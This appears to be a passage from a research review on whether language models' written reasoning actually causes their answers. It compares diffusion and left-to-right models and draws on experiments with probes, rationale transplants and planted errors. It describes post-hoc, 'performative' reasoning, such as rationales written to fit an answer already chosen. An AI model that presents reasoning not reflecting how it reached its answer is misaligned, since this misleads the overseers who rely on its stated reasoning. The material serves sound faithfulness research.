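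Even with these problems, the gap between 57.3% and 97.1% shows that the content of a justification can change the verdict. But in an ordinary run, LLaDA's verdict was settled before the model had written a sentence of justification, so the gap doesn't show that the justification changes the verdict there. Its influence matters when the verdict is forced to come later, as in Devasier's experiment.

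### Supplying the correct answer

A rationale written after the answer can still be a correct solution. The instruction-tuned LLaDA-8B answered 1,419 of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems wrongly. For each of these, Horvitz and colleagues placed the correct answer in the answer slot and let the model fill in the reasoning. A model trained to grade mathematical steps rated 38% of the new rationales correct, and GPT-4o rated 43% correct. For rationales from the base model, the figures were 31% and 36%.

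In one problem, Ms. Warren runs at 6 mph for 20 minutes and then walks at 2 mph for 30 minutes. LLaDA first calculated both distances as 2 miles and answered 4. When the correct answer, 3, was already on the canvas, it calculated the walk as 2 × 1/2 = 1 mile and added the distances correctly.

Here the experimenters supplied the answer, so we know the model didn't derive it from the rationale. The working is still valid, which shows that a rationale can be correct without being faithful. We can't conclude that backfilled rationales are correct about 40% of the time in general, because the model had failed these problems and was given the right answers to work towards. In ordinary answer-first runs, it sometimes works towards a wrong answer.

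Probability theory explains how an answer can improve the reasoning that comes before it on the page. If $c$ is the question, $r$ the rationale and $a$ the answer, then

$$p(r \mid c, a) = \frac{p(r \mid c)\; p(a \mid c, r)}{p(a \mid c)}.$$

Fixing the answer favours rationales that are plausible for the question and that would also lead to that answer. Suppose that without the answer, the model gives a correct rationale a probability of 0.2 and a flawed one 0.8. The correct rationale leads to the answer 3 with probability 0.9, and the flawed one with probability 0.1. Once 3 is in place, the probability of the correct rationale rises to

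$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69.$$

If the fixed answer is wrong, the same calculation favours flawed reasoning that leads to it.

Multiplying the formula by $p(a \mid c)$ shows why reading a finished response can't reveal how the model wrote it:

$$p(a \mid c)\; p(r \mid c, a) = p(r \mid c)\; p(a \mid c, r).$$

The left side is the probability of writing the answer and then the rationale, and the right side is the probability of writing them in the opposite order. If a model's probabilities are perfectly consistent and it samples from them, a given text is equally likely in either order. Real models aren't perfectly consistent, and most decoders favour the top prediction, so order affects the text in practice. A mismatch between the rationale and the answer may then raise suspicion, but a good match is only weak evidence that the rationale came first.

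### Reopening the answer

Liao and Li also studied what happens when the decoder reopens an answer but leaves the rationale in place. They used 150 multiple-choice questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The canvas had a space for evidence, 64 positions for the rationale and one for the letter of the answer, and the models had 32 steps. Liao and Li added the evidence at step 20, when the models had already committed to every answer. At step 24, they masked either the answer alone or both the rationale and the answer.

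The correct evidence consisted of the sentences that support the right answer. In the corrupt version, a wrong answer replaced the right one in those sentences. A third version stated that no evidence was available. The table gives the average accuracy of Dream-7B, LLaDA-8B and iLLaDA:

| Evidence | Nothing reopened | Answer reopened | Rationale and answer reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41.3% | 55.6% | 96.7% |
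| Corrupt | 41.3% | 37.1% | 8.7% |
| None | 41.3% | 42.0% | 33.6% |

When only the answer was reopened, the models picked the same letter as before in 71.8% of cases, despite having the correct evidence in view. That fell to 43.3% when the rationale was reopened too, so the old rationale seems to preserve the old answer. Generating more text alone doesn't explain the improvement, because reopening everything lowered accuracy when there was no evidence.

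However, reopening the rationale both removes the old text and gives the model 64 blank positions in which to use the new evidence. Some of the jump from 55.6% to 96.7% may come from having those positions rather than from removing the old text.

The effect also depended on the model and the type of answer. On 100 questions with short written answers instead of multiple-choice options, reopening the rationale as well as the answer raised the share of exact matches from 8% to 54% for LLaDA and from 4% to 67% for iLLaDA, but only from 65% to 66% for Dream. In this format, Dream's old rationale apparently did little to stop it from using the new evidence.

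### Transplanting a rationale

To separate the content of the rationale from the space it takes up, Liao and Li moved rationales between runs. Two runs of the same model on the same multiple-choice question received opposite evidence at step 2. At step 24, the experimenters copied all 64 rationale positions from one run into the other, masked the answer and let the model fill it in again. The receiving run kept its own evidence. As a control, they shuffled the copied tokens among the same positions. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the three models:

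| Rationale in the receiving run | Run has correct evidence | Run has corrupt evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 70.4% | 29.1% |
| From the run with opposite evidence | 54.0% | 48.2% |
| The same copied tokens, shuffled | 86.2% | 23.8% |
| All masked | 96.9% | 9.1% |

Replacing a run's own rationale with one from the opposite run moved accuracy in the expected direction in both columns, by 16.4 and 19.1 points. The question, the evidence and the rest of the procedure stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the content of a rationale can affect an answer filled in after it.

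Liao and Li also compare the copied rationale with its shuffled version and find a larger average effect, 28.3 points. This shows that token order matters as well as which tokens are present. But shuffled text isn't fluent, and the model's answer may depend on the evidence instead, so comparing two readable rationales measures the effect of content more cleanly.

The rationale could have this effect without containing any reasoning. HotpotQA answers are often names, dates or places. If "1945" appears in the copied text and is also one of the options, the model may just match the two. Devasier masked label words to try to prevent this kind of copying.

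For early answers, the main limitation is that the transplant replaced all 64 positions, whether each token had committed before or after the original answer. The model may have written some of the text to fit that answer. Such text can't have caused the original answer, but it can steer a new one once the original is masked. The transplant therefore shows what a rationale can do when the model answers again, but not how the model reached its first answer.

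### Which tokens matter

Liao and Li then asked whether a few tokens carry most of the influence. With the answer masked, they removed one rationale token at a time and recorded how much the probability of the model's earlier answer changed. If $d$ is that answer, $x$ the canvas with the answer masked, and $x_{-j}$ the same canvas with rationale token $j$ masked too, the score for token $j$ is

$$s_j = \big|\log p(d \mid x) - \log p(d \mid x_{-j})\big|.$$

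If removing a token lowers the probability of the earlier answer from 0.8 to 0.4, its score is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. They then reopened the highest-scoring tokens along with the answer, and compared the result with reopening the same number of tokens at random. This used 50 questions, with Dream and LLaDA, and correct evidence:

| Rationale tokens reopened | Highest scores | Random, average of five draws |
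|---|---|---|
| 16 of 64 | 49% | 45.6% |
| 32 of 64 | 66% | 49.2% |
| 48 of 64 | 70% | 59.4% |

Reopening only the answer gave 46% accuracy, and reopening all 64 rationale tokens gave 99%. The scores pick out tokens that matter more than average, but reopening the top three quarters still left accuracy 29 points below a full reset. The old answer's influence seems to be spread across the rationale.

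Masking one token at a time can miss influence that several tokens share. If a date appears twice in the rationale, masking only one copy may leave the answer unchanged because the other copy is still there. Both copies would then get low scores, even though masking them together might change the answer.

Liao and Li also measured dependence in the other direction, by masking the answer and recording how much the probability of each rationale token changed. The top quarter of the tokens accounted for 97.3% of this effect. But reopening the tokens with the highest scores on this measure was no better than reopening random ones. The rankings for the two directions had a correlation of only 0.115, so the tokens that depend most on the answer are mostly not the ones the answer depends on. A close link between an answer and a sentence in the rationale therefore doesn't establish which one influenced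 the other.

### Resampling the tokens that came first

To settle the question for a single response, an experimenter could replace the rationale tokens that committed before the answer and check whether the answer changes. In the 100-token example, the test would go as follows:

1. Restore the canvas from just before the answer committed, with the 23 early rationale tokens visible and the other 77 still masked.
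2. Mask the 23 tokens and let the model fill the same positions again, sampling at random so that each version is different.
3. Let the model predict the answer from each new canvas, and compare it with the original answer.

The 77 later tokens stay masked throughout because they were masked when the model first committed the answer. Kim, Choi and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the earliest tokens and resampling the rest.

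If $R_1$ is the original set of early tokens, $R_1'$ a resampled set and $a$ the original answer, the effect of the early tokens is

$$E = P(\text{answer} \neq a \mid R_1') - P(\text{answer} \neq a \mid R_1).$$

The second term measures how often the answer changes when the early tokens stay the same. It is zero if the decoder always takes the top prediction. If the answer never changes in 100 resampled versions, the true rate of change is probably below about 3%, because a 3% rate would produce no changes in 100 tries only about 5% of the time.

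An unchanged answer could still be misleading. A capable model might replace "8 + 5 = 13" with "5 + 8 = 13" and give the same answer because it is still using the sum. The experimenter should therefore separate versions that change an intermediate result from those that change only the wording. If the model rarely produces a different result on its own, the experimenter could insert "8 + 5 = 15", although this would test the model on text it would be unlikely to write.

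If the answer then changes to 15, the model can take its answer from the written sum. That sum was on the canvas when the model committed the original answer, so it is a likely cause of that answer. If the answer stays at 13 both when the sum is altered and when all 23 tokens are masked, the model can reach 13 from the question without those tokens.

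## Do left-to-right models also settle on an answer before they reason?

Autoregressive models often settle on an answer before they reason, especially on easy questions. Researchers can predict some of the models' answers from internal activations before the models write any reasoning. But an autoregressive model that reasons first still writes its answer last, so the reasoning can change it, whereas a masked diffusion model can make its answer permanent before it fills in any of the reasoning.

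### Cutting the reasoning short

According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for its answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, compared with more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Without any reasoning, the model got 82% to 96% of the science questions right, but only 28% of the algebra problems.

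Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model extra positions to compute over but no content, and accuracy didn't rise. The small diffusion models studied by He and colleagues did benefit from extra blank positions, but they had been trained to predict what belonged there.

### Reading an answer before the reasoning starts

More recent studies look for the answer inside the network, using a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the network's activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning began. Their probe is the difference between two averages,

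$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ is the average activation for questions the model went on to answer "yes", and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ the average for "no". The closer a new question's activation is to the direction of $w$, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes".

They report the probe's AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. They also took 50 correct responses per model and task and replaced the reasoning, either with dots or with a version altered to imply the wrong answer. These are averages over the five models:

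| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points | 7% | 68% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points | 1% | 18% |
| Judging sports statements | 0.910 | 9.4 points | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points | 6% | 32% |

On anachronisms, the probe could predict nearly every answer in advance, and the models hardly needed their reasoning. Yet wrong reasoning changed 68% of the answers, so an answer that can be predicted early can still be easy to change.

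The logic results show that a weak probe result doesn't rule out an early answer. The models gave the same answer for 94% of these questions when dots replaced the reasoning, so they could usually reach it without written steps. The answer may have been encoded in a form that this simple probe couldn't detect, or the models may have worked it out in the few tokens after the dots.

To test whether the direction $w$ influences the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model wrote. This changed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. In one response about Lionel Messi, pushing the model towards "yes" led it to write that Messi is a basketball player and then to call an implausible sentence plausible. The push also acted on the answer tokens, so it may have changed some answers directly rather than through the reasoning. In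 the one reasoning model they tested, GPT-OSS 20B, the probe was weaker on most tasks and the push had almost no effect.

### Easy questions settle earlier

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning: a probe, a forced answer (interrupting the model and asking it to choose an option immediately), and a second language model that read only the text so far.

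On MMLU, the probe and forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the text revealed a choice. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses (41%), the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from start to finish. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues also compared how quickly the probe and the text reader gained accuracy during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its internal answer even on the hard GPQA questions.

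MMLU mostly tests recall and GPQA needs several steps of reasoning, so the two differ in more than difficulty. But model size had a similar effect on MMLU alone. The probe could decode the answer early in the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, but its accuracy started near chance in a 1.5-billion-parameter version. The same question is presumably harder for the smaller model.

Even on questions that need reasoning, models often settle on an answer well before the reasoning ends. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced the model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning and recorded its confidence. They define the "commitment boundary" as the sentence that raises confidence most. If confidence starts at 0.20 and is 0.25, 0.31, 0.90 and 0.93 after the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence. Across four tests, Gemma 4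 26B reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. They excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, so the average boundary would probably come earlier if all questions were included.

Scalena and colleagues call the sentences after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning they have little or no effect on the answer. When they altered 20% of the numbers in those sentences, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of cases, compared with 61% when they altered numbers before the boundary. But altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the model's answers, so the later sentences can still affect the answer.

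*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in nine models on seven tests. At each step, the researchers checked whether the model had internally committed to the correct answer and whether its text had reached that answer. The two agreed on only 61.9% of steps. They count a model as committed when the answer's probability exceeds 0.3, which is barely above the 0.25 of an even split among four options, though they report stable results for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5.

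### Whether the written steps carry weight

Two studies from September 2026 seem to disagree about how a task's difficulty affects the role of the written steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* planted an error in one step of each correct solution by Gemma 2 9B, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

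They had planted wrong numbers in GSM8K and misleading statements in the other two, so they also tested misleading statements on GSM8K and wrong numbers on a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. The misleading statements spread to the answer in only 6.5% of cases, while the wrong numbers did so in 64.5%. Task difficulty therefore seems to matter more than the kind of error. The kind of error still matters, because misleading statements spread in at most 24.2% of cases on the same arithmetic task.

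A model could recover from a planted error without having settled on its answer in advance. It may detect the wrong number and redo the calculation from the question, which is easier on an easy problem.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used chains of two to six lookups among invented names. For example, a prompt might state "The guardian of Blick is Dorv" and "The rival of Dorv is Mirel", then ask for the rival of Blick's guardian. The model writes each intermediate name before the answer. The researchers replaced the activations at one of these names with activations from a run where that step gave a different name. If the model uses the written step, its answer should change to the one that follows from the new name.

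In Qwen3-4B, the answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the replaced activations were at a random position. Editing the name in the text raised the rate to 88.2%. The gap between text edits and activation replacement was largest on the easiest chains, at 20.2 points, so text edits may overstate how much a model normally relies on its steps.

The figure for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% at every chain length. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six, so the written steps mattered less on harder problems. Text edits showed a similar decline, so the activation method alone didn't cause it.

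Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. A model can't recall facts about invented names, so even the shortest chain requires it to look something up. Many GSM8K and MMLU questions, however, may need no written steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also kept only correct, properly formatted runs, which left 120 of 250 for the smaller model. Its correct runs on long chains may be unusual.

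### Probes, forced answers and commitment logs

A probe can also succeed by detecting a word the model is about to write, even if the model has not settled on an answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this on puzzles with several possible answers, using one probe trained to predict the final answer and another trained to predict which candidate the model would name next. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, the next-candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time. The final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. The final-answer probe's accuracy was also at chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote its conclusion, but reached 85.7% one token before.

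Han and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen3-8B on MMLU. Before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter, the probe for the final answer was 40 points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter. When the model answered wrongly, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was detecting the model's choice and not just the correct answer. The model, task and type of probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so it's unclear which difference reversed the result.

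With a masked diffusion model, an experimenter can record the step at which the decoder commits the answer. This requires no interpretation of the activations:

| | Probe | Forced answer | Commitment log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Autoregressive | Autoregressive | Masked diffusion |
| What it records | A prediction based on activations | The answer if the model stops now | The step at which the answer becomes permanent |
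| Needs training | Yes | No | No |
| Interrupts the response | No | Yes | No |
| Answer can still change | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row assumes a decoder that never changes a position after filling it. Until the decoder fills a diffusion model's answer slot, the top prediction there is more like a forced answer, because later steps can change it.

DeepSeek-R1 had a confident answer from the start in 41% of its responses. This figure isn't comparable with LLaDA-8B's answer-first rates, because a network can commit to an answer long after first predicting it.

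### Answer probabilities partway through a solution

Horvitz and colleagues compared the two kinds of model more directly on GSM8K. They measured the probability of the correct answer partway through a solution and tested how well it predicted whether the final answer would be right. LLaDA-8B wrote from left to right, with a reserved answer slot at the end. They paused the autoregressive models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, every five tokens, added "The answer is" and measured the probability of the correct answer.

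LLaDA's probabilities predicted final correctness much better than the autoregressive probabilities through most of the solution. The autoregressive probabilities were only weakly informative until late, and early on they were worse predictors than the entropy of LLaDA's answer slot, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answer.

But the two probabilities answer different questions. Let $c$ be the question, $r$ the reasoning so far, $r'$ the reasoning still to come and $a$ a one-token answer. If a diffusion model's probabilities are consistent, the slot gives

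$$p(a \mid c, r) = \sum_{r'} p(r' \mid c, r)\; p(a \mid c, r, r'),$$

an average over all the ways the solution could continue. The interrupted autoregressive model gives the probability of $a$ if the reasoning stops at $r$. Suppose a model would finish a solution correctly 90% of the time, but would give the right answer only 20% of the time if interrupted now. The first measure would be 0.9 and the second 0.2, and the first is naturally the better guide to the finished answer. A closer comparison would let the autoregressive model complete each partial solution many times and count the correct answers, although this would take far more computation.

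The samples also differed, because each model generated its own solutions. Horvitz and colleagues kept only the autoregressive models' solutions that ended within 128 tokens, which left 703 of 1,319 for Llama and 578 for Qwen. This filter probably removed many of the harder problems, and a narrower range of difficulty can weaken a correlation.

LLaDA's advantage also doesn't show that it had settled on an answer earlier. If hard questions give low probabilities from the start, those probabilities will predict failure even when the model hasn't settled on an answer.

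### An answer that can still change

Left-to-right and masked diffusion models both settle easy questions early. DeepSeek-R1 often had its answer to MMLU questions from the start, and LLaDA usually reached its final answer almost immediately on Lee and colleagues' short-answer tasks. The two can differ on harder questions. DeepSeek-R1's answer emerged along with its reasoning on GPQA, whereas LLaDA, when free to generate tokens in any order, produced the answer first more often on the hardest MATH-500 problems than on easier ones. When a question needs more reasoning, an autoregressive model writes it before the answer, but LLaDA can write much of it afterwards.

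An autoregressive model can use the stored activations of all earlier tokens, so an early answer can persist through the reasoning without appearing in the text. A standard masked diffusion model keeps only the visible text between steps, so an early answer doesn't carry over to the next step unless the decoder has committed it.

An autoregressive model's early answer may also be too inaccurate to use as its output. Qwen2.5-7B did poorly when Yu and colleagues made it give the answer first. When an autoregressive model reasons first, it can correct a wrong early answer, but it can also replace a correct one with a wrong one. For example, if it settles on 13 pens for Ana and then writes "8 + 5 = 15", it may output 15. A masked diffusion model that has already committed 13 will output 13 whatever sum it writes.
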